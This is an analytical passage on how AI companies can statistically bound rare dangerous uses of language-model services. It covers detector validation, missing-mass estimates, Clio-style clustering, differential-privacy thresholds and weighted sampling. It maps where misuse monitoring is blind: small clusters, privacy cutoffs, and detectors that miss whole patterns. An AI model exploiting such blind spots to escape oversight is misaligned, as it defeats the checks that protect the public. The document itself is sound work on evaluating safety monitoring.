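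Such audits are practical when missed cases are fairly common. But if one conversation in a million is dangerous and the detector catches 90% of them, only one unflagged conversation in ten million is a missed case. To show that missed cases are no more common than this, people would have to read 30 million unflagged conversations and find no dangerous ones. At a minute each, that is 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. An audit of one million would still take about eight years, and would only bound missed cases at three per million. The company could get the same bound on all dangerous conversations by reading a million at random, without a detector.

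The alternative is to assume a value for sensitivity, and the choice can greatly affect the result. Lambros and Wilson, in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used language models to sort 6,639 reported incidents into 20 categories of security risk. Precision ranged from 13% to 93% across categories. For one type of source, they had no direct measurement of sensitivity in 16 categories, so they assumed it was about 1%, with wide uncertainty. After these corrections, the plausible ranks of some categories spanned ten or more places.

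### The cost of validating a detector

The company can also test the detector on conversations it already knows to be harmless or dangerous. It needs harmless ones to measure the false positive rate and dangerous ones to measure the sensitivity.

At a prevalence of one in a million, half the flags will be real only if the false positive rate is also about one in a million. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below this level takes about three million labelled harmless items with no flags among them. A detector that flags none of 1,000 harmless conversations could still have a false positive rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million. *SITO* estimates precision at 100% wherever the detector made no false positives, so it also reports a cautious figure that uses the upper limit of the false positive rate.

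The company doesn't have to label all three million by hand. Almost all ordinary traffic is harmless, so the share of random conversations that a detector flags is, for practical purposes, an upper limit on its false positive rate. But a detector that never flags anything would have a false positive rate of zero, so the company also needs dangerous examples to measure how many it misses.

Suppose it has m independent examples of dangerous conversations, and the detector catches all of them. A detector with sensitivity Se would do this with probability Se^m. The lower bound on sensitivity at 95% confidence is the value at which this probability is 5%:

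Se = 0.05^(1/m)

If the detector catches every case, ten cases support a sensitivity of at least 74%, 30 support at least 90%, 59 support at least 95%, and 299 support at least 99%. If it misses one, the lower bound falls to 61% with ten cases and 85% with 30.

A safety argument should use this lower bound instead of the observed sensitivity of 100%. With ten test cases and a clean sample of a million, the bound is three divided by 74%, or about four per million. But the 5% risk of error has to cover both the bound on sensitivity and the bound on confirmed cases, and splitting it equally raises the result to 5.3 per million.

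For the most dangerous uses, a company may not have ten confirmed cases, or any. It can ask experts or a language model to write some, but these synthetic cases may not resemble real ones. If a detector catches all of 1,000 synthetic cases, the formula gives a sensitivity of at least 99.7%, but only for cases from the same source. If a fifth of real dangerous conversations take a form that nobody thought to include, and the detector misses all of those, its real sensitivity is at most 80%. If the 1,000 cases are variations on ten scenarios, they may provide little more information than ten independent cases.

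To test its analysis tool Clio, Anthropic had Claude write 19,488 synthetic conversations on 18 concerning topics, such as making illegal drugs. Clio assigned 84% of them to the right topic, compared with 94% of synthetic conversations on ordinary topics. Anthropic attributes some of the difference to Claude writing the concerning conversations evasively, which made them lower in quality. Real requests come from people who want an answer, so a detector could do better or worse on them than on synthetic examples.

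Synthetic cases can still help build a detector. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* trained small classifiers on the internal activity of language models to recognise spam and dishonesty. Adding examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the classifiers worse. This suggests that synthetic examples provide some useful information, but much less than the same number of real examples would.

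Real test cases can also be unrepresentative. Edwards and colleagues stress that error rates measured on the validation data have to hold in the population under study. Confirmed cases of misuse come disproportionately from people the company caught, and people who conceal their purpose may look very different.

### Comparing two imperfect detectors

A company without reliable labels can compare one detector with another. Anthropic did this with a random sample of Claude conversations. A version of Claude scored each conversation for concern from one to five. Across Clio's groups of conversations, the average score had a correlation of 0.71 with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged.

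The comparison revealed weaknesses in the classifiers, which flagged 60% of conversations in a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes. Some of these conversations may not have broken any rules, so the percentages are not sensitivities. The model may also have refused some of the requests that the classifiers missed. But if the sensitivity for a dangerous use were as low as 31%, a clean sample of a million would give a bound of almost ten per million.

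A correlation between groups does not give the error rate for individual conversations. If both detectors missed the same kind of dangerous request, their scores would still agree, and the comparison would not reveal the problem. This seems a real possibility when both are language models or were trained on similar examples.

Anthropic treated the concern scores as the correct answers for this comparison, after checking them against human scores for 200 conversations. The two sets of scores ranked the conversations similarly, with a correlation of 0.84. Half of the 200 were chosen at random, and Anthropic's automatic tools had already flagged the other half. A hundred random conversations would almost certainly contain no example of a one-in-a-million use, and the flagged half could not include a case that the tools had missed. The check therefore gives good evidence about common kinds of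 concerning content but very little about rare ones. Anthropic cautions that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

### Scanning everything

A detector is automatic, so a company could probably afford to run it on all its traffic instead of a sample. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. At that price, analysing 100 million conversations a day would cost about $49,000 daily.

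But scanning everything increases the number of flags. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, reviewers would receive 100,000 false alarms a day, enough to occupy more than 200 people full time at a minute per flag. A second automatic stage can reduce the number of false alarms, as in the two-stage screening that Sharma and colleagues used. If the second stage removes 99% of the false alarms and loses 10% of the true cases, reviewers read only about 1,000 false alarms a day, but overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%.

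A full scan removes sampling error, because every conversation passes through the detector, but it leaves the detector's own errors. With a perfect detector, the chance of missing all D dangerous conversations in a day was about (1 − f)^D, where f is the fraction of traffic examined. If each dangerous conversation in that fraction has an independent chance Se of detection, this becomes:

(1 − f × Se)^D

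Scanning every conversation makes f equal to one. With 90% sensitivity, a scan that finds nothing rules out two or more dangerous conversations that day. It doesn't rule out a single one, because the detector would miss it 10% of the time. With 30% sensitivity, a scan that finds nothing rules out nine or more. With 1% sensitivity, it rules out 299 or more, the same as a perfect detector applied to a 1% sample.

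By this calculation, running a very poor detector on every conversation can give a tighter bound than carefully reading a small sample. If people read 10,000 random conversations, able to recognise every dangerous one, and find none, the upper bound is still 30,000 dangerous conversations a day, about 100 times the bound from the scan with 1% sensitivity.

The weak point is the assumption that each case has an independent chance of detection. Random sampling misses conversations by chance, so someone who keeps asking for dangerous help will probably appear in a sample eventually. But a detector's misses tend to follow a pattern, so one that does not recognise requests in a particular language or style may miss the same person every day.

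Suppose a detector always recognises nine kinds of dangerous conversation and never recognises a tenth. If all ten kinds are equally common, its sensitivity is 90%. If ten dangerous conversations occur one day, all of the tenth kind, the detector is certain to miss every one, although the formula gives that a chance of one in ten billion.

Meletis and colleagues point out that absolute proof that a population is free of an infection would require testing every individual with a perfect test. A company without a perfect detector can scan every conversation and also have people read a small random sample of all conversations in full. The bound from that sample is weak, but it also covers dangerous conversations the detector misses, provided the readers can recognise them.

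## Categories too small to appear in a sample or a report

A company can measure a detector's errors only for a use that someone has already defined. To find uses that nobody has thought of, researchers group a sample of conversations by topic. Small groups tend to be missing from the results, either because the sample contains none of their conversations or because the company leaves them out of the report to protect users' privacy. If a study of 250,000 conversations leaves out groups of fewer than 100, a use has to occur in about one in 2,100 conversations, or 47,000 a day, to have a 95% chance of appearing in the results.

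### The long tail

Most kinds of language model use are uncommon. Zipf's law, which the linguist George Zipf made famous with word counts, is a simple model of this. Under this law, the share of the category at rank r is proportional to 1/r, so the second most common category is half as common as the first, and the third is a third as common as the first.

If a service had a million uses whose frequencies followed this law, the most common use would make up 7% of conversations and the top ten would make up 20%. Each of the 900,000 least common uses would appear in fewer than one in 1.4 million conversations, but together they would make up 16% of conversations.

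The figure of a million uses is arbitrary, but it gives a top-ten share close to one measured in real usage. In the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude, the ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai traffic in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026, so more of the traffic had moved into smaller categories. This fall doesn't show how far the tail extends, and rare, high-consequence uses are probably near its far end.

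A random sample of a million conversations from the imaginary service would contain only about 217,000 of its million uses. The missing 783,000 would account for 15% of all the service's conversations.

### Estimating the traffic that a sample missed

This 15% is the *missing mass*, the share of all traffic that belongs to categories absent from the sample. On a real service nobody has a full list of uses, but it's possible to estimate the missing mass from the sample alone. The method goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked on it as part of the effort to break the German Enigma cipher, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. Count the categories that appear exactly once in the sample, call this number f₁, and divide by the number of conversations:

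missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

This works because a conversation removed at random from the sample can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its category is new to the remaining conversations only if that category appeared exactly once in the full sample. The share of conversations whose category appeared exactly once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next conversation will belong to an unseen category.

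A category with prevalence p is absent from n independent draws with probability (1 − p)^n, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all categories. The category appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), so the expected value of the estimate f₁/n is the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1). Each term in the second sum has one fewer factor of 1 − p, so the estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/n.

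About 150,000 uses would appear exactly once in the sample from the imaginary service. Dividing that by a million gives 15%, which is the right answer.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error is at most 0.617/n for a sample of n conversations, however the traffic is distributed. For a million conversations, the typical error is therefore no more than 0.08 percentage points. No method could guarantee a mean squared error below 0.25/n, so there is little room for improvement. The missing mass itself varies little from sample to sample. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a result that the chance of it exceeding its average by more than ε is at most e^(−ε²n). With a million conversations, it will be more than 0.17 percentage points above average at most 5% of the time.

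An error of 0.08 percentage points is tiny compared with 15%, but it amounts to 785 conversations per million, or 78,500 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. If a sample of the same size contained no instances of a use, the rule of three would give a bound of 300 a day. The 0.08-point guarantee is therefore far too loose to be informative about a use that occurs once in a million conversations.

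If no category appears exactly once in a sample, the estimated missing mass is zero. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against assuming that there is no missing mass, and notes that no estimator gets its relative size right for every distribution, however large the sample. Suppose three conversations per million are one of a kind, and the rest belong to a few large categories. A sample of a million will contain none of the unusual ones about 5% of the time. So even in the best case, the upper bound on the missing mass can't be lower than three per million, the same as for a single category defined in advance.

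### Missing traffic and danger

Missing mass measures how much traffic falls in categories absent from the sample, not how dangerous that traffic is. A missing mass of 15% could consist entirely of harmless requests, such as crossword clues and obscure recipes. But if there are 100 million conversations a day, a missing mass of only 0.001% is 1,000 conversations a day, and all of those could be about nerve agents.

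The missing mass also depends on how finely researchers divide the traffic. OpenAI's Signals programme has 23 labels, and a sample of a million messages will almost certainly include every label that is at all common. Its missing mass is therefore close to zero, but only because dangerous requests share labels with harmless ones. If researchers treated every differently worded request as its own category, the missing mass would be close to 100%.

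*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* uses a version of the estimate that counts only "interesting" categories. Applied to dangerous uses, it would divide the number of dangerous categories that appear exactly once by the sample size, n. If one dangerous category appears exactly once in a sample of a million conversations, the estimated combined prevalence of all unseen dangerous categories is about one in a million. This is closer to the quantity needed for a safety argument, but someone must first recognise the category as dangerous. When the sample contains no dangerous categories, the estimate is zero and the bound has to come from the rule of three.

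### Predicting what a larger sample would contain

The missing mass gives the share of traffic in unseen categories but not the number of those categories. The statistician Anne Chao proposed an estimate of the number in 1984, which also uses f₂, the number of categories that appear exactly twice:

unseen categories ≈ f₁² / (2f₂)

If many categories appear once and few appear twice, many more probably did not appear at all. The formula is best read as a lower limit, because the very rarest categories have almost no effect on the counts. In the sample from the imaginary service, f₂ is about 32,400, so the formula gives 347,000 unseen uses, less than half of the true 783,000.

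Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted took up a related problem in 1976, when they estimated how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His works contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of which appear only once. They calculated that a newly discovered body of work of the same length would contain about 11,400 words that were not in the old one. The basic formula for the number of new categories, if the sample grows by t times its original size, is an alternating series:

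new categories ≈ f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

This works well for t = 1, which doubles the sample, and predicts that another million conversations from the imaginary service would reveal about 125,000 new uses. But for t = 9 the first three terms are 1.3 million, −2.6 million and 8.4 million, and later terms are even larger. Small chance variations in the counts can then cause errors larger than the answer itself. Efron and Thisted reduced the weight of the later terms, which makes the method usable for somewhat larger values of t.

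In 2016, Alon Orlitsky, Ananda Theertha Suresh and Yihong Wu showed how far ahead any method can predict the number of new categories that further sampling would reveal. The limit, as a multiple of the original sample size, grows only with the logarithm of that size. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so a sample of a million conversations can support predictions about something like 14 million more, or a few hours of traffic. That sample is too small to predict how many kinds of use appear in a whole day, let alone a year. Even a perfect prediction would only give the number of new categories, without identifying them.

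### How Clio forms its groups

Anthropic's analysis tool Clio, now called Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, 2026), is an example of how a rare use disappears from a report even when it is in the sample.

A small Claude model first summarises each conversation in one or two sentences. Its instructions are to leave out names and other proper nouns but to be specific about anything harmful. When Anthropic checked 200 summaries by hand, 96% were accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations about several topics sometimes omitted requests, although they usually kept the more harmful ones.

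Another program then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. The *k-means* algorithm sorts these lists into k clusters. It starts with k centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Every conversation is placed in exactly one cluster, even if it fits none of them well.

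Clio next discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A larger Claude model reads 50 random summaries from inside each remaining cluster and 50 from just outside it, then names the cluster. As a final privacy check, a model reads the names and descriptions and removes any that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. Claude also arranges the clusters into broader categories, so an analyst can start with a few dozen headings instead of several thousand.

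Suppose one conversation in the sample is about making a nerve agent. K-means will probably put it into a larger cluster, perhaps one about chemistry homework. Anthropic's cost estimate for Clio assumes clusters of 100 conversations. The naming model reads 50 summaries from each cluster, so the chance that it doesn't read the nerve agent summary is 50% in a cluster of that size and 95% in a cluster of 1,000. Even if the model reads it, its instructions are to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries rather than one or two.

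A rare conversation grouped into a larger cluster would not stand out as a misfit. Anthropic's reviewers found that about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there. At that rate, a sample of a million would contain about 30,000 such conversations.

If a conversation is unusual enough, k-means might put it in a cluster by itself, which Clio then discards for being too small.

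Cluster names can also overstate harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that they tend to emphasise the most concerning conversations in a cluster and can make ordinary ones sound harmful. This is partly deliberate, because some of the naming instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. A dangerous use that made up a tenth of a cluster might therefore affect its name. One conversation in 100 is much less likely to, and it can't if the model that names the cluster never reads that conversation's summary.

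Clusters are unreliable for small categories for two other reasons. The tool produces different clusters when run twice on the same data, and it assigns each conversation to only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic recommends measuring how common something is by having Claude answer a multiple-choice question about each conversation, and using the clusters only to understand the conversations that received each answer.

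### The effect of a minimum cluster size

Even if clustering worked perfectly, putting every conversation of a certain kind in one cluster with nothing else, a minimum cluster size would still hide the category unless it was fairly common.

With a sample of 250,000 conversations and an assumed minimum of 100, a category that averages exactly 100 conversations per sample would fall short nearly half the time, because the count varies by chance. To have a 95% chance of reaching 100, it has to average 117, a prevalence of about one in 2,100 conversations. The table gives the results for other minimums, with cases per day again based on 100 million conversations.

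| Minimum cluster size | Average number needed in the sample | Prevalence needed, sample of 250,000 | Cases a day at this prevalence | Prevalence needed, sample of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no minimum) | 3 | 1 in 83,000 | 1,200 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 1 in 16,000 | 6,300 | 1 in 64,000 |
| 100 | 117 | 1 in 2,100 | 47,000 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,053 | 1 in 240 | 421,000 | 1 in 950 |

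The same figures give the upper bound for a category absent from the published results. With a minimum of 100, the bound is 39 times higher than for a sample in which someone has checked every conversation and found no cases. The company would need a sample of 117 million conversations, more than a day's traffic, for a use that occurs once in a million conversations to appear in the report.

Clio also requires each cluster to include a minimum number of accounts. A cluster of 500 dangerous conversations from one person would have enough conversations, but Clio would still drop it.

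A minimum count for publication hides less when researchers ask a multiple-choice question, because the answers have to add up to the total. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, the tool reports that 70 of 100 conversations in a cluster show low frustration and 29 show medium frustration. The only other answer is "high", so the remaining conversation must show high frustration, even though a count of one is too small to publish. Researchers who asked whether each conversation involved a particular dangerous use could reveal a single case in the same way, if the classifier recognised it.

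### Why differential privacy hides single cases

A minimum cluster size is a rule of thumb, and it does not always protect people. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that an analysis will produce almost the same results whether or not any particular conversation is in the data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one conversation, and let E be any set of possible reports. The guarantee is that

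Pr(report from D is in E) ≤ e^ε × Pr(report from D′ is in E) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. A typical choice is ε = 1 and δ = one in a million.

Let D contain one conversation about nerve agents, and let D′ be the same data without it. Let E be the set of reports that reveal the use. If no report from D′ could be in E, the first term on the right of the inequality is zero, so the probability that the report from D reveals the use is at most δ, or one in a million. This limit follows from the definition, so better engineering can't avoid it. With ten such conversations, applying the inequality ten times raises the limit to about 1.3%.

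*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Clio with this guarantee, built at Google. The system adds random noise when it chooses cluster centres and measures cluster sizes, then skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. A language model names each remaining cluster from a noisy list of its most common keywords, without seeing any conversations. The keywords come from a fixed set of about 200, so unusual subjects often have no keyword. In one example, the system put a conversation in which a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

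Liu and colleagues tested the system on a public collection of chatbot conversations. When they tightened the privacy setting for the clustering step from ε = 10 to ε = 2, and the setting for the keyword lists from ε = 5 to ε = 1, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Topic coverage, the share of the non-private version's topics that the private version also found, fell from 72% to 8%. A smaller change, to ε = 8 and ε = 4, removed only 11% of the clusters but reduced topic coverage by 36%. They suspect that the method systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, but they could not determine which from their evaluation.

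Readers might not notice the loss. A language model that compared summaries from the two versions chose the private ones 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because they were broader and simpler.

Liu and colleagues also tested how well a single case could be detected from the output. They wrote 100 conversations, one of them about a sensitive medical topic, and ran the system 200 times, leaving that conversation out of half the runs. They then used a simple detector to predict from the summaries whether the conversation had been included. It scored 0.53 with differential privacy and 0.58 without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So a case that made up 1% of the data was hard to detect even without differential privacy, although a better detector might have done better on either version.

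Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *Calliope*, took a different approach, which makes the threshold easy to calculate. A language model writes a summary and a few keywords for each conversation. The system counts how many conversations have each keyword, adds random noise to the counts, and keeps only the keywords whose noisy count is above a threshold τ. A language model then proposes topics based on the surviving keywords and sorts the conversations into them. The threshold, rounded up to a whole number, is

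τ = c × (1 + ln(c/δ) / ε)

where c is the largest number of keywords that one conversation can contribute. With five keywords per conversation, ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, ln(c/δ) is 15.4, so τ is 5 × 16.4, which rounds up to 83.

The noise makes the threshold of 83 conversations approximate. A keyword that occurs in 95 conversations passes 95% of the time, one that occurs in 72 passes 5% of the time, and one that occurs in a single conversation has about a six in a billion chance of passing. With the stricter setting ε = 0.1, the threshold rises to 777.

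A better algorithm could lower these thresholds somewhat but could not make rare keywords visible. Urania's formula for selecting keywords is a little more exact and gives 66 for the same settings. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) notes that earlier work had shown this kind of noise to be nearly optimal in most cases under the standard guarantee.

More data would help, because the threshold is a number of conversations, not a share of them. If the company ran Calliope on a full day's traffic of 100 million conversations, a use that occurs in one in a million would appear in about 100. A keyword specific to that use would probably pass the threshold, but the use would still be unlikely to become a topic, because Calliope gives the language model only the most frequent keywords and asks it for topics that cover the majority of the conversations. The instructions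 for writing keywords also favour the type of request over specialised terms.

A report can include a topic that nobody asked about. If no keywords pass the threshold, the language model suggests topics from its general knowledge of what people might discuss. A heading about weapons in such a report would not, by itself, be evidence that anyone discussed weapons.

### Anthropic's pilot for outside researchers

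In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a pilot in which three outside groups studied Claude usage through Anthropic Insights. The groups were from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, none of them from business customers. The researchers chose the questions but saw only the names, descriptions and sizes of the conversation clusters.

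The tool dropped clusters below the minimum size or merged them with others, so some of the published clusters combine unrelated activities. Anthropic's staff then read every cluster and removed or redacted some of them. These held 4.28% of conversations in the Stanford study, 3.85% in the Oxford study and 2.96% in METR's. (The Oxford figure leaves out one question whose results Anthropic withdrew completely, because it suspected that bad wording had made them misleading.)

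Anthropic released most of the clusters that described misuse, withholding only those that described how people had got around its safeguards. It gave the researchers a reason for each change. This seems a sensible compromise, since publishing working methods would help others copy them. In all three studies, the affected clusters were larger than average, so they did not contain especially rare uses.

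But withholding 4% of conversations, or about 40,000 per million, leaves a very large gap for anyone trying to bound a rare use. People who get around safeguards matter especially in a study of dangerous use. Outside researchers could rule out a rare use in the withheld part only by relying on Anthropic's account of what it had removed.

The gap left by omitting small clusters will probably grow. Before publication, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the clusters. They identified no one but linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic responded that it would "substantially" raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. Academic work on privacy also supports higher minimums. Cohen and colleagues cite an attack that extracted private information from a Clio-like system despite its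 minimum cluster sizes.

A higher minimum category size better protects privacy but makes the results less useful for studying rare uses. If the minimum rose from 100 to 1,000, a use would have to occur 421,000 times a day, instead of 47,000, to have a 95% chance of appearing in a study of this size. Anthropic could offset this by enlarging the sample tenfold.

### Safety runs without minimum sizes

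Anthropic does not apply these limits when it uses Clio to look for misuse. In safety runs, it keeps small clusters, skips the final privacy check, and can trace results back to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff see the output. The limits on published studies therefore don't show what Anthropic itself can find.

Without the minimum, staff could in principle find much rarer uses. A use that occurs in one in 83,000 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 250,000. But someone would still have to notice it among thousands of clusters, and k-means will usually have grouped it with something more common.

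The cases Anthropic describes all involved a lot of traffic. Besides the network of accounts producing search-engine spam, Clio revealed many accounts using the same complicated prompt for sexual roleplay and several accounts reselling access to Claude. A person who asks once for help with a weapon doesn't create a pattern like these.

Anthropic keeps the number of clusters Clio uses secret because it could reveal how much coordinated misuse can occur before it shows up as a separate cluster. Clio is therefore likely to miss misuse below some volume, even without a minimum cluster size. Anthropic says Clio is not useful for finding rare but very consequential behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

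Staff can reduce this problem by narrowing the data before clustering. In the months before the 2024 US election, Claude picked out conversations related to American politics or voting, and Clio clustered only those. Some of the clusters led to further runs, manual review and the removal of accounts. If such a filter kept one conversation in 1,000 without losing any dangerous ones, a use found in one in a million conversations would make up one in 1,000 of those that remained. But someone has to choose the filter's subject beforehand, so it can't help with a danger in a field that nobody has thought to check.

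## Sampling likely cases more heavily and forecasting rarer ones

Reviewing only suspicious conversations gives no information about the rest. A company can instead use a risk score to set each conversation's chance of being sampled, so that reviewers read many suspicious conversations and some ordinary ones. This gives much better estimates of misuse that the score partly detects, but it does little to rule out misuse that the score misses. If a company reviews all of the 1% of conversations with the highest scores and a random million of the rest, and finds nothing dangerous, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous use is still about three per million conversations.

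### Weighting a sample

Suppose a company wants to know how many conversations a day involve writing scam messages. A classifier splits the day's 100 million conversations into a high-score group of one million, of which 5% are scams, and a low-score group of 99 million, of which 0.01% are scams. The total is therefore 50,000 + 9,900 = 59,900 scams, or about 0.06% of conversations. The company doesn't know the scam rates or the total, and can review only 10,000 conversations.

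A simple random sample of 10,000 would contain six scams on average. The standard error of the estimate would be about 24,500 scams a day, or 41% of the true figure.

*Stratified sampling* means drawing a separate sample from each group. If the company draws 2,000 conversations from the high-score group and 8,000 from the low-score group, it will find about 100 scams in the first and probably none or one in the second. The sample now contains far too many scams for its size, so the company has to weight each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. A high-score conversation had one chance in 500 and counts as 500 conversations. A low-score conversation had one chance in 12,375 and counts as 12,375. If reviewers find 100 scams in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is:

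100 × 500 + 1 × 12,375 = 62,375 scams a day

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator gives an estimate of the total number of cases by summing 1/πᵢ over the cases found, where πᵢ is the chance that case i enters the sample. The estimate is right on average, because a case with a 1 in 500 chance of selection adds 500 to the total one time in 500, which averages to 1.

The standard error falls to about 12,100 scams a day. A simple random sample would need 41,000 reviews to do as well.

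Finding more cases does not always make the estimate more precise. If the company split its 10,000 reviews equally between the groups, it would find about 250 scams, but the standard error would rise to 14,300. Most of the uncertainty would come from the low-score group, where each scam found would change the estimate by 19,800.

A company can also give every item its own chance of selection, proportional to some measure of size, instead of forming groups. Facebook (2019) samples posts this way to measure how often people see forbidden content, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. If the same item can be drawn more than once, the usual formula is the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator. It adds up 1/pᵢ for each case drawn and divides the sum by m, where pᵢ is the chance that a single draw picks that item and m is the number of draws.

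### YouTube and Pinterest

*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) explains how YouTube uses weighted sampling to estimate the share of videos that break each of its rules. To get within 20% of the true share, YouTube needs about 100 violating videos in the sample. (A count of 100 rare events typically varies by about 10, so the 95% margin is about 20.) For the rarer kinds of violation, a uniform sample more often than not contained none. Finding 100 cases of a use that occurs in one in a million conversations would take a simple random sample of about 100 million conversations.

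The best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of the share of violations at each score. If videos with one score are 100 times as likely to break a rule as videos with another, YouTube should sample them only ten times as heavily. In the scam example, the share of violations is 500 times as high in one group as in the other, so the best ratio of sampling rates is about 22. The split of 2,000 and 8,000 gives a ratio of 25, which is close.

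With this method, YouTube more than tripled the number of violations in its samples and narrowed the confidence interval by over 30%, about as much as doubling the number of reviews would have.

Weighted sampling can also miss violations among low-score videos. If past samples contained no violations among these videos, a program that sets sampling rates from those samples might estimate the prevalence there as zero and stop sampling them, and later samples could not correct the estimate. People who break the rules may also learn to make videos that get low scores. Liu's remedy is to draw a share λ of the sample, between 10% and 50%, without using the score.

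Confidence intervals can also be misleading, because the sample from the low-score group often contains no cases by chance, and the usual formula then treats that group's contribution as certain. When this happened in one of Liu's simulations with 1,000 reviews, the standard error was on average 40% too small. In a second simulation, designed to resemble YouTube's videos, intervals based on a bell curve were unreliable until the sample reached about 100,000. YouTube uses a more cautious method, the stratified Wilson interval. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address the same problem at Waymo, the self-driving car company, in *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*.

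Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a newer system that has run daily at Pinterest, an image-sharing service, for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a given policy. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to

w = C × (s + ε)

where C is the number of views that day, s is the risk score and ε is a small positive number that keeps every item in play, however low its score. A language model labels the sampled items, and the Hansen-Hurwitz formula corrects for the unequal chances. Because the score only affects who gets sampled and never serves as a label, a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

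Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, the share of violations in Pinterest's samples was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high as when it sampled by views alone. Because the actual prevalences are confidential, Dobi and colleagues demonstrate the gain in precision with a simulation. With 10,000 labels and a base rate of 0.5%, using the score made the interval about 46% narrower. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-score items then had very large weights. Making the simulated score much worse at separating violations from ordinary content left the estimate accurate but widened the interval by 63%.

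These savings are large, but they are for categories much more common than the most dangerous uses of a language model. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in these areas, and Dobi and colleagues say that very low base rates still lead to wide daily intervals. False alarms are a problem here too, and just one on a heavily weighted item can move the whole estimate. When the estimate jumps, the system therefore relabels the same items, and experts check the most influential ones.

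### Meta's upper limits

When a sample contains too few cases for an estimate, a company can publish only an upper limit. Rosen (2019), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition*, explains that samples of views at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, often contained few or no violations of the rules on child sexual exploitation, terrorist propaganda, suicide and self-injury, and sales of drugs and firearms. For each of these policies, Meta therefore reported only that violations made up no more than 0.04% of views in the third quarter of 2019.

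Such a limit depends mostly on the size of the sample. By the rule of three, a random sample of 7,500 views with no violations would give a limit of 0.04%, whether the true figure was one in 10,000 or one in a billion. The limit was 0.03% six months earlier, in Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019), and 0.05% in Facebook's *CSER Data Snapshots* (2020). Rosen warns that changes of a few hundredths of a percentage point in these limits don't indicate a real difference, so this rise isn't evidence of steady deterioration.

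Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a range for common categories. Adult nudity and sexual activity, for example, made up 0.07% to 0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026. That is rare by everyday standards, but about 750 times as common as a use that occurs once in a million conversations.

Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, describe how Facebook researchers calculate upper bounds on the prevalence of violations when it is between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. They had about 1,000 new human labels per policy per day, and on many days none marked a violation. On those days, bootstrapping, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the labels, gives an estimate of zero. Their method divides content into five to ten groups by risk score and adds a fraction of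 an imaginary violation to each, so no group's estimate can be zero. It then weights each group's estimate by the group's share of all content and reports a 97.5% upper bound.

The researchers could pool labels over at most 30 days, because a longer period would hide sudden increases. That gives about 30,000 labels. If a simple random sample of this size contains no violations, the 97.5% upper bound on the violation rate is 0.012%, or 12,300 conversations a day for a language model service with 100 million daily conversations.

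Cheaper labels could lower these limits considerably. Pinterest's system can process over a million items a day, and Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its next reports will use AI tools to help measure prevalence.

### Why a risk score does not tighten the bound

When reviewers look where cases are most likely and find none, even a good risk score lowers the bound only if the company makes an assumption about how good the score is.

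Suppose group h contains a share W of all conversations, and reviewers read n random conversations from it without finding a dangerous one. They could still have missed up to about 3/n of the group, which is 3W/n of all traffic. Without further assumptions, all the dangerous conversations might be in the group where this number is largest. The overall bound is therefore the largest value of 3W/n in any group. (It isn't the sum over groups, because dangerous conversations in several groups would give reviewers several chances to find one.)

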